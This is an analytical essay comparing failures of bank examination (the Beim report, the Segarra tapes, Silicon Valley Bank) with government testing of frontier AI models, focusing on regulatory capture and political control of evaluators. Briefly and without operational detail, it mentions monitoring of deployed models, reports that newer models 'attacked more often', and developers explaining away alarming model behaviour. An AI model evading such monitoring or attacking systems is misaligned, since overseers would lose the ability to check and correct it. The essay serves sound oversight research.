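No study has removed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which are essential. But the Dallas case shows that legal powers alone are not enough. The right of entry and the penalties remained after the move, but hardly anyone was left to use them. Correia and colleagues cite an estimate that the OCC has more than 3,000 full-time examiners and the Federal Reserve more than 2,300. By comparison, if an AI specialist costs $250,000 a year, the American testing centre's entire $10 million budget would pay for 40.

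Standardized accounts can mislead when nobody inspects the firm, as the savings institutions' capital ratios did. But every institution filled in the same form, so researchers could later remove the doubtful items and see what had happened. AI developers mostly choose their own safety tests and how to report the results, so an evaluator cannot compare those results across developers in the same way.

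For AI evaluators, the lack of past failures may be the hardest gap to fill. A bank examiner can learn what a failing bank looks like from hundreds that have failed, and can later find out whether a rating was right. An evaluator who calls a model dangerous has no such record to check the judgement against. UK AISI's comparisons between models show which are more capable or worse behaved, but not how likely any of them is to cause a disaster.

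The top banks in Hirtle and colleagues' study did not need more formal demands than other banks, but they were talking to officials who could restrict their dividends, so the findings do not show that evaluators could manage without sanctions. The testing agreements give AI evaluators no comparable power, and developers cannot easily predict when the Commerce Department will again use export controls, as it did against Anthropic.

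A failing bank also typically gets worse over about five years, so a visit every 12 or 18 months has a fair chance of catching the problem. By contrast, UK AISI saw Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability improve markedly within a month, and a developer may release several models in a year. AI would need something closer to the continuous examination of the largest banks than to periodic visits. But these studies mostly leave out the largest banks, because researchers could not find anything similar to compare them with.

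## Why have bank examiners seen problems and failed to act?

Examination makes banks safer on average, but examiners sometimes find a serious problem and do little about it. Outsiders rarely learn why, because the files are confidential. In three cases involving the Federal Reserve, however, much of the internal record has become public. The Federal Reserve has a Board in Washington, which sets policy, and 12 regional Reserve Banks, which do most of the examining. Two of the cases concern the New York Fed and one concerns the San Francisco Fed.

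### The Beim report

In the spring of 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim to find out why the institution had failed to catch the financial crisis at the banks it supervised. Beim was a finance professor at Columbia University and a former banker. Eight senior staff helped him, and he could ask anyone any question as long as the results stayed secret. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, his team was bolder because nobody expected the report to become public.

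The team interviewed dozens of employees. Examiners said they were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting a superior. Their findings went through several layers of vetting, where colleagues compromised on milder wording, so the bank often received a weaker demand than the evidence supported. Several staff thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks when looking for problems and following up on them. Specialists who came in to examine a particular risk complained that the "relationship managers" stationed at each bank controlled access to the bank and protected it.

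One supervisor told the team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in", meaning that officials had begun to serve the banks they oversaw. Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused. Yet staff had noticed risks building up before the crisis and had given long presentations about them. Beim told ProPublica that none of the presentations had ended with a decision to act.

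Beim's 27-page report urged the New York Fed to hire experts who would challenge accepted views, even if some were disruptive, and to grade employees on their willingness to contradict the boss. Dudley thanked him, and Beim says he heard nothing more from him about it. The New York Fed says it has taken steps to adopt the recommendations. The report became public only in 2011, when the commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis released it among hundreds of other documents.

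Interviews held after a disaster cannot show how often deference changed a decision, and the people interviewed may remember their doubts as clearer than they were. But the report is hard to dismiss, because they were insiders criticising their own institution in what they believed was private.

### The Segarra recordings

After the crisis, the New York Fed began stationing specialist examiners inside the largest banks. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, joined its team at Goldman Sachs on 31 October 2011. Worried by what she saw, she bought a small recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014.

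Many of the recordings concern a deal that Goldman made in January 2012 with Santander, a Spanish bank that needed to meet a new capital requirement. Goldman charged about $40 million to hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which reduced the capital that Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady" and thought it made Santander look healthier than it was. But the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him against claiming powers that the Fed did not have.

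Segarra found a clause in the deal that seemed to require Goldman to obtain a "no objection" from the Fed. When the team asked about it, a Goldman executive said the clause was there for Goldman's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. One examiner later worried that they had pushed too hard and might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future. The team discussed sending a non-binding letter of concern, but it is not clear from the recordings whether they sent it. Silva thought the questioning had worked anyway, because Goldman's executives had been nervous and had apologised for how the Fed learned of the deal.

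Segarra's assignment was to find out whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it had no policy that met the Fed's guidance, and specialists from the Fed's teams at other banks agreed when she presented her evidence in April 2012. A Goldman executive had told her that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. In May, however, a colleague pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts. Silva then tried to change her mind in a tense 40-minute meeting, repeatedly asking, "But can't we say they have a policy?"

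Silva wanted to say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but had to improve it dramatically. He believed he had lost credibility when he argued that the Santander deal was fraudulent and the Fed's lawyers thought this absurd. He expected to lose more if the team made another claim that the lawyers would reject. Segarra offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it, but this did not satisfy him.

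A week later, when she had been in the job for seven months, Silva fired her, saying the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to "substitute [her] own judgment for everyone else's". She sued, claiming retaliation. A judge dismissed the case without ruling on the merits, because the facts did not fit the statute she had sued under. The New York Fed says it fired her purely for poor performance, and it rejects the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman says it has long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts and that her claim was "just plain wrong".

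Segarra chose when to record, and the tapes give some support to her manager's complaint that she was blunt and interrupted people. On the disputed finding, two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners told ProPublica that Goldman's code would not count as a firm-wide policy under the Fed's guidance. The tapes don't establish why she lost her job, but they do record her managers pressing her to change a finding before she submitted it, less than three years after Beim had told their institution to encourage disagreement.

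### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held deposits for technology companies and their investors. Most of the money was uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. SVB had invested much of it in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

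The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of SVB on 28 April. Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it in less than seven weeks. They could read the whole supervisory record and interview the people involved, but the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that they also had the benefit of hindsight. The table compares what the supervisors knew with what they did. In the CAMELS ratings, 1 is the best.

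| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | SVB's risk managers lacked authority, tools and resources | Kept the management rating at 2 |
| May 2021 | Managers reacted to problems instead of finding them | Kept management at 2 and liquidity at 1 |
| November 2021 | SVB had basic flaws in its planning for large withdrawals | Issued six findings but postponed the next ratings |
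| May 2022 | The board, risk programme and internal audit were inadequate | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | SVB was failing its own liquidity stress tests | Cut the overall rating to 3, the first downgrade since at least 2017, and liquidity to 2, which is still satisfactory |
| November 2022 | SVB's model of interest rate risk was unreliable | Issued one finding and planned a further downgrade |
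| December 2022 | Clients had moved out $49 billion that year | Sent senior officials a warning memo |
| February 2023 | SVB had "significant safety and soundness risks" | Briefed the Board |

Silicon Valley Bank failed before supervisors could complete a further downgrade of its rating. When it closed, they were also still drafting a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its main weaknesses.

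By then SVB had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. The oldest dated from June 2019. But the total overstates how much the examiners had understood. In the Federal Reserve's published list, only seven of the 31 findings concern liquidity or interest rates, the risks that sank the bank, while 13 concern computer systems, data or information security. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how SVB handled interest rate risk in 2020 and 2021, but had mentioned them only as advice.

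SVB is therefore a mixed case. Its supervisors knew that the bank managed its risks badly, and they were slow to act. They do not seem to have realised how quickly this could destroy the bank, since in January and February 2023 they still had few concerns about how much cash it could raise.

SVB was not unusual in this respect. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 failures of smaller banks and, according to the Federal Reserve, concluded that many examiners had identified the main risks but acted too late. Such reviews leave out the banks that recovered while examiners waited, so they cannot show how often waiting is a mistake.

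### Were the rules at fault?

The review also blames changes in the rules. A 2018 law and the regulations that followed raised the threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years. The new rules also exempted SVB from some requirements and gave it years to meet others. Under the old rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. It would also have had to deduct $1.9 billion of unrealised losses from its reported capital. The review acknowledges that if the old rules had stayed in place, SVB might have limited its growth to avoid them.

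The American Action Forum, a think tank, disputes the emphasis on the 2018 law and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) blamed supervision itself. He argued that tougher rules would not help because examination had come to resemble management consulting and had distracted examiners from the core risks to a bank's finances.

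The rules and the examiners probably both contributed. Tighter liquidity rules would have forced SVB to act sooner without anyone having to exercise judgement. But from July 2022 an important rule did require SVB to hold enough liquid assets to get through 30 days of stress, and the bank's own tests indicated that it did not. The review concludes that supervisors should have demanded an immediate remedy. They never cited the breach, so weak rules cannot explain all of the delay.

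### Why examiners hold back

Examiners get most of their information from a bank's own staff and can easily adopt the staff's explanations too. SVB's managers called the 30-day shortfall "operational", meaning that the bank had the assets but had not arranged to turn them into cash quickly enough. Supervisors used the same word, which made a breach of the rules look like a minor administrative problem. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* puts the shortfall at roughly $18 billion at the end of August 2022. In October, managers changed the assumptions behind the test, which lowered the amount required by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew about the change but put off judging whether it was reasonable until a review due in 2023.

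An AI evaluator who cannot see the training records is at least as exposed to this, for example when a developer blames alarming behaviour on a faulty test environment.

Examiners also want firms to keep talking to them. The Fed official who worried about discouraging Goldman could legally demand information from the bank, but the law could not make Goldman mention a deal that nobody had asked about. Goldman had volunteered this one, two days before it closed. AI evaluators have no such legal power, so they have more to lose by annoying a developer.

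Decisions that need everyone's agreement tend to come late. The San Francisco Fed had the authority to change SVB's ratings itself, but in practice it sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington, who also graded its performance as a supervisor. They rated it "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2018 to 2022, and in 2022 they praised the superior ability of its SVB team. The review suggests that the staff's double role encouraged San Francisco to defer to them. The memorandum of understanding needed input from the San Francisco Fed, two parts of the Board's staff and the California regulator, and it was delayed while they considered whether to include the results of further examinations.

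Examiners can also raise their own standard of proof without any change in the law. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure in the years after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, though no written policy required this. In the autumn of 2021, the team at SVB considered rating its governance as deficient, but supervisors decided that they lacked enough support for a downgrade, partly because a previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months before. They needed no such support to keep the old rating, even though the new evidence counted against it.

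It is uncertain how much of this came from the change in policy. The review says the effect is hard to judge, and bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, calls the review's conclusions about it the most interesting but also the most nebulous. Beim found similar caution in New York in 2009, long before the policy changed, so the pressure may have worsened caution that already existed.

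Confidentiality then hides the delay from people who might object to it. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the San Francisco Fed's board. After supervisors discussed downgrading his bank, senior officials considered removing him from the board but decided against it, partly because his departure might have revealed confidential information and alerted the market, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The risk of a run was a good reason for caution, but the secrecy also kept depositors, investors and journalists from asking why so many findings were unresolved.

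The risk of starting a run is a weaker reason for secrecy in AI than in banking, because a leaked result about an AI model would not normally start a run on its developer. Evaluators still have trade secrets to protect.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Rotating examiners is meant to stop them from growing too close to one bank. The New York Fed usually tries to move its examiners every few years, and the 2023 review also suggested rotations. SVB was an unplanned test of this, because its growth brought in a new and larger team in 2021. On the old team, one examiner typically covered liquidity, interest rates and investments. The new team's first liquidity examination produced six findings in an area the old team had rated strong. Some of the flaws breached guidance that applied to banks of every size, so stricter standards for large banks do not fully explain the difference.

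Bringing in new examiners therefore probably helps to find problems, although the new team was also larger and more expert, and nobody can separate these effects. Rotation did much less to speed up action. The new examiners needed months to learn about the bank, and they hesitated to contradict a rating that their colleagues had just given. Requiring new teams to start without an inherited rating might reduce this hesitation, but these cases offer no direct evidence either way.

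Another remedy is to separate the people who gather facts from those who decide what to do. The New York Fed tried something like this after the crisis by giving risk specialists their own managers and control of their own examinations. But the specialists also had to answer to the senior Fed official at the bank, and one of Segarra's fellow specialists complained that it was unclear who had the final say. At SVB the decision-makers were further away, which led to more consultation and delay. Separation seems to work only if the examiner's finding reaches the decision-maker unaltered and somebody has to decide by a fixed date.

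Recording dissent could meet the first of these conditions. If Silva had accepted Segarra's offer, the file would have contained both her conclusion and her superiors' reasons for rejecting it, and anyone reviewing the case later could have judged between them. The SVB reviewers lacked such a record for the 2020 examination. They found no discussion of lowering the management rating, which could mean either that nobody thought of it or that nobody wrote it down.

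The New York Fed says employees already have several ways to raise concerns. These formal channels do little for examiners who expect to suffer for using them, and Segarra's manager had advised her to sound less definite unless her colleagues agreed. The three cases don't show whether a written record of dissent would change decisions. But keeping one would take little effort, and it would help later reviewers even if it changed nothing at the time.

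Examiners can also put the same questions to several banks at once, which the Federal Reserve calls a horizontal review. This makes an unusual bank easier to spot and lets examiners compare its managers' explanations with other banks' answers. The reviewers thought the lack of such comparisons contributed to the early mistakes about SVB's liquidity. When SVB finally took part in a horizontal review in 2023, the preliminary conclusion was that its stress tests were inadequate. But supervisors had delayed acting for part of 2022 while they waited for that review.

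### The Federal Reserve's changes since 2025

The Federal Reserve has since changed how it supervises banks. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, set new priorities in August 2025, and *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) turned them into instructions for staff. Like the OCC and FDIC rule, these put material financial risks ahead of processes and paperwork. Examiners may no longer issue vaguely worded findings, and they must close a finding as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, according to American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says the principles contain a presumption against horizontal reviews and should make findings rarer.

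Supporters see this as a remedy for arbitrary discretion. An examiner who can criticise any procedure, in private and in general terms, can impose large costs on a bank without making it safer. SVB is a good example for them, because it had nearly twice as many open findings about technology and data as about liquidity and interest rates. Bowman said the approach was "sharpening" the focus of supervision, not narrowing it (Federal Reserve, 2025). Industry groups praised the principles, while her predecessor, Michael Barr, who had led the SVB review, criticised them (Sweet, 2025).

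Defenders of the older approach can cite the same record. In 2021 SVB was profitable, and the clearest warnings were about process, such as unrealistic stress tests and weak internal checks. An examiner who had to show a material financial risk might have waited even longer to act. The memo also says that no component of a bank's rating should count for more than the others. Under this new principle, supervisors would have found it harder to justify cutting SVB's overall rating to 3 in August 2022, when only one of the six components, management, was rated 3.

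Bowman also commissioned an independent review of SVB's failure and announced its first findings in September 2026. She said they supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*, 2026). In November she said supervisors had identified SVB's vulnerabilities but failed to address them in time, and she called for faster action (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks*, 2026). Barr's review had reached the same conclusion about the delay. He and Bowman disagree about how strict supervision should be, so their agreement makes this part of the diagnosis fairly secure.

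In October 2026, Bowman announced that the Federal Reserve would organise supervision into five regions and put one regional leader in charge (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). A clearer chain of command could shorten the search for consensus that delayed action at SVB, but it could also make a single leader's reluctance harder to overcome. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

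The Federal Reserve also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards. According to Barr's review, an earlier increase of this kind left SVB under lighter supervision while it tripled in size. The more expert team took over less than two years before the bank failed.

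## How would capture of AI evaluators show itself?

The supervisor who told David Beim about seeing "the capture set in" at the New York Fed meant something subtler than bribery. Regulatory capture is a steady shift in a public body's work, away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry it oversees. Scholars have explained it in several ways, and each kind of capture would show up differently in the testing of AI models.

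### How an industry captures its examiners

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) challenged the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Stigler pointed out that a government can do things for firms that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American air routes and had not let in a new major airline since 1938. The airlines gained a great deal from this while each passenger lost a little, so the airlines had far more reason to lobby than passengers did.

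AI testing that the industry had captured in this way might look strict. Large developers would support requirements, such as secure testing facilities, that they could easily afford and newcomers could not. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Stigler to argue that big technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather let courts apply existing law on fraud, contracts and injury. His argument is weaker against voluntary testing, since a company that skips the tests can still sell its model.

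*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, models what an agency can sell to the firm it examines. In the model, Congress decides how much to pay the firm. The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm's costs are low, which it can hide but cannot forge. If it hides the proof, Congress pays the firm too much, and the firm can share the gain with the agency. This deal is possible only because the agency knows something that Congress doesn't.

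Suppose an AI evaluator finds a flaw that would cost the developer $50 million if it became public. The developer can't hand over cash, so it hints at a well-paid job. Perhaps only one cent of every dollar the developer spends this way benefits the evaluator, so silence is worth up to $500,000 to the evaluator. The government could offer a bigger reward for reporting flaws, though public pay scales would hardly allow it. It could reduce what the developer stands to lose, for instance by accepting a quick repair, which is close to the response that Laffont and Tirole favour. It could also make sure that somebody else sees the result, so that the evaluator can't hide the flaw by staying silent.

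Secret results therefore make collusion easier. But evaluators who can't delay a release have less to offer a developer in exchange for favors than bank examiners have to offer a bank, because the developer can often just ignore an unwelcome finding.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that regulators can be captured without any deal, because they are more likely to accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, regard as having higher status, or know socially. This matters most when the evidence is complicated and officials have to decide whose judgement to trust. It may explain why Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors repeated the bank's word "operational" for its cash shortfall. AI evaluators are exposed to it too, since some used to work alongside the developers' researchers. This kind of capture is also the hardest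 to detect, because a captured official would sincerely deny it.

### A test for capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought that scholars were too quick to allege capture whenever an industry liked a decision. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which they edited, sets out a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture must first identify a public interest, in terms that others can dispute. They must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about. The shift must also be consistent or repeated.

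Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which regulation still does some good. The remedy depends on the type: evaluators who find real flaws but are too lenient about release dates need better safeguards, while a programme that only gave dangerous models official approval would be better abolished. Carpenter also described "corrosive" capture, in which an industry tries to weaken its regulation instead of using it against rivals.

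### What job moves show

People who allege capture often point to officials who move to the industry they oversaw, but this evidence is ambiguous. An examiner who hopes to work for a bank might go easy on it, but banks also want to hire people who understand the rules and can spot problems, and an examiner can show those skills by being tough.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large set of publicly available CVs of American bank regulators to test two explanations for moves from regulators to banks. One is that examiners trade leniency for jobs, in which case more of them should leave for banks when enforcement is light. The other, which they call regulatory schooling, is that officials acquire expertise that banks will pay for. They found that departures rose when enforcement was intense, although arrivals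 rose by more, and concluded that this pattern fit regulatory schooling rather than a trade of favours. However, figures on worker flows cannot show whether a particular examiner went easy on a future employer.

Studies of individual officials elsewhere have reached different conclusions. Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). Their results mostly fit the idea that lawyers who hope to move to private practice enforce the law more aggressively, though there were limited signs of leniency in some groups. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

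The difference may lie in what the future employer wants. A law firm wants someone who wins cases, while a firm that files patent applications wants them granted. An AI developer will gladly hire someone who found a flaw in its safeguards, but has less reason to hire someone who argued for delaying its model. Job prospects may therefore make evaluators thorough about flaws that engineers can fix and hesitant about anything that would delay a release. All the publicly documented repairs concern security or safeguards, which fits this explanation, but those are also the easiest problems to fix.

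AI evaluators have few potential employers, which strengthens whatever effect job prospects have on their work. Under American law, a senior examiner who has been in charge of examining a bank must wait a year before working there, but can still work at thousands of other banks. A similar rule would bar an AI evaluator who had tested every major developer's models from most of the companies that could use the evaluator's skills.

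### Applying the test to AI

The most obvious public interest in testing is that officials and the public learn accurately, and in time, what dangerous things a model can do. But according to NIST, CAISI's official mission is also to serve as the industry's main contact in government and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. The administration assigned these tasks openly, so an official who helps a developer may just be doing the job, and the help alone is not evidence of capture.

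| Fact | Shift away from accurate, timely knowledge? | Industry action behind a shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators need developers' permission and often their computers | None on record | None on record |
| Some evaluators used to work for developers | None on record | None on record |
| Companies commented on the framework in draft | Unknown, because the text is secret | They took part, with unknown effect |
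| The maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30 | Probably | Some companies wanted 14 days |
| Smaller companies fear that the framework favours large ones | Possible | Not shown |

Dependence on developers creates an opportunity for capture. A model whose weights are secret often runs on the developer's own machines, so the developer can control how many questions evaluators ask and how long they have. It could respond to an embarrassing report by cutting both next time. Proving capture would require showing that evaluators softened or dropped a finding to protect their access, and no such case is public. UK AISI depends on access too, yet in October 2026 it published a damaging analysis of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and reported that OpenAI's newer models attacked more often than its older ones.

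The record of the American centre, CAISI, is harder to interpret. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Softer testing could explain this, but so could secrecy or a lack of staff. Transformer says UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

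Hiring from developers also shows only that capture could happen. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, and Collin Burns came to CAISI from Anthropic. Nobody has shown that either company placed them there or that they favoured a former employer. UK AISI has recruited from elsewhere as well as from developers, and in September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

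The unpublished framework offers clearer evidence of industry involvement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and in early August the White House discussed the finished version with a group that also included Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room. Governments routinely consult the firms they oversee, but it is unusual that nobody else could see the text, so outsiders cannot compare the versions before and after the companies commented.

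The reported contents do not show who prevailed. Companies are to submit models as close to launch as possible, which gives testers something like the real product but less time to influence it. Access during the review will be tightly controlled. Nolan thinks this may stop a company's own staff from using the model freely, which a developer is unlikely to have asked for.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework's records. In September the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found them only "very partly" revealing. The government later declined to produce key documents, despite having reached an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The secrecy conceals documents that could prove or disprove capture,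 though it does not itself prove capture.

The shorter review period comes closest to meeting the test for capture. The most thorough tests take several weeks, so the cut from 90 days to 30 in Executive Order 14409 probably reduced what evaluators could learn, and companies wanted a shorter period. But officials had their own worries about American competitiveness, so the companies may not have caused the cut. The order also created a review where none had existed. Even if lobbying caused the cut, a single episode would not be a repeated pattern.

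The smaller companies fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval, a complaint that resembles Stigler's airline example. According to Nolan's sources, the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. People disagree about whether this helps smaller companies by sparing them a review or hurts them by denying them the apparent approval.

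Procurement may show who is right. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy. If agencies or large businesses began to insist on reviewed models, and small developers could not get a review, the framework would work as a barrier to entry. The test for capture would still require evidence that large developers had sought that barrier. In June 2026, OpenAI asked for CAISI to be strengthened. That is the opposite of corrosive capture, but a company might make such a request either because it values good testing or because it expects testing to burden its rivals.

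### When politicians control the evaluators

Evaluators can also defer to the politicians who oversee them. The public may lose the same findings whether evaluators defer to companies or politicians, but the remedies conflict, because closer White House control could protect evaluators from companies while exposing them to political pressure.

Collin Burns's removal is a clear example of political control. Burns left Anthropic, gave up valuable stock and moved across the country to run CAISI in April 2026. The White House forced him out after four days, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the administration after refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Officials did not publicly explain the removal. In August,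 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, was still asking the Commerce Department by letter for its justification (Khanna, 2026).

If officials were concerned about Burns examining a recent employer, they could have kept him away from Anthropic's models instead of removing him. They had no general objection to people from AI companies, since Christiano stayed. There is no public evidence that a rival developer asked for the removal, so the removal does not meet the test for capture. It may still make recruitment harder, because candidates who would have to give up a developer's salary and shares now know that the government job might last less than a week.

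The halt to public reports came in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The pause was to last while agencies carried out the new executive order, and it came amid worries that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those worries would be a good reason to leave a working attack out of a report, which evaluators can do without withholding the rest. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", which does not explain why the public reports had to stop.

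Members of both parties objected. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

Publication has since partly resumed. On 8 July CAISI released its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. A joint British and American report on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed on 23 July, and one on GLM-5.3 came later. By early December NIST had also listed new guidance on testing and incident response, but no report since June devoted to an American developer's model. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it reported, in a story carried by ABC News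 in November, that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

These reports still include American models for comparison. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 with their safeguards off. The text shows that some American models are much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but it does not name those models or the companies that make them, or report how well their safeguards work.

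American developers might want the centre to publish detailed reports on Chinese models and almost nothing about American ones, but a government competing with China might want the same without any prompting. The halt reduced what the public knows, though nobody has produced evidence that a developer asked for it. It may also have changed less than it appears, because the centre's best-known reports on American models date from 2024.

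The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna also complains that, according to reports, CAISI's latest evaluations leave this out. The omission might suggest political interference, or only a change in priorities, but it is poor evidence of capture by the American industry, because it is hard to see what an American developer would gain from it.

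### The White House reporting line

The White House has also been drawing the centre's staff closer. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that in about April 2026 Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, to help manage the centre. By October the administration was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the two men. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. In November two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press (AP) that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

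Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money, and the events of June give this view some support. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government restricted it, but the test results had little influence on the decision. Evaluators who report directly to the people in charge might have more influence.

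An informal arrangement is still a poor way to keep the White House informed. If a finding changes after a conversation that nobody recorded, Congress can't tell who asked for the change or why. A formal reporting line, with the evaluators' original conclusion on file, would give the White House the same information and leave Congress a record to check.

Political control of the centre can also give industry influence over it. Transformer lists several business leaders among the people the president was listening to during the dispute over Mythos and Fable. A company that can persuade the White House does not need to capture the centre's staff. The Carpenter and Moss test could still detect this, but investigators would have to look for industry influence at the White House instead of in the testing office.

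### Expertise and separate assessors

An evaluator that tried to prevent capture by hiring no one from AI developers would probably know too little. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where mistakes are likely, and might think to ask whether a penalty had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. The bank cases support this to some extent, since a larger and more expert team found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank that its predecessors had missed. Beim also recommended hiring experts, provided they were willing to disagree.

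This is a good argument for hiring from industry, but safeguards are still necessary. Evaluators can sell their shares, avoid evaluating a former employer's models for a time and work alongside colleagues with other backgrounds. These precautions are harder in a small office, where the person who must step aside may be the only one who understands the problem. More staff would help protect the centre's independence as well as speed up its work.

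The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to check the NSA's judgement about which models the executive order covers. In October 2026 it proposed that the Defense Department designate the centres, with candidates including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also proposed that NIST publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", which would let small companies see why they had been left out.

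By Laffont and Tirole's reasoning, a second assessor would make collusion harder, because two organisations would have to stay silent to hide a result. The assessors could also catch honest mistakes. They would be less effective against the kind of capture Kwak describes if they hired from the same few companies, and they might share the outlook of the defence agencies that fund them. The federation counts their existing work for those agencies as an advantage. That work does mean they know the subject and can handle secrets, but it also gives them a reason not to embarrass a customer.

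In late September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposed a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argued that claims about AI safety rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. "Entirely" overlooks UK AISI's published work, but the worry about who selects and pays the tester is sound. Independent funding would address that worry, but it would not give evaluators a right to see a model without the developer's permission.

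## Can independent evaluators inside the company close the gap?

Outside evaluators could learn much more about a developer by working in its offices. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the access an employee has, so they can examine the developer's live systems, question its staff and read its internal records. METR, the nonprofit that is also reviewing UK AISI's July incident, carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026 and took part in another at OpenAI that summer.

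Unlike testers who access a model through an interface, evaluators inside the company can find out what staff use the model for, which systems it can reach, what software monitors it and whether anyone reads the alerts. A developer could build a copy of these systems for remote testers, but Charnock and colleagues point out that testers would struggle to check the copy against the original, which changes constantly.

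METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used an intermediate approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared models with METR and answered a detailed questionnaire about their internal use of AI. METR learned things it could not have learned through any interface, but it largely had to rely on the companies' answers.

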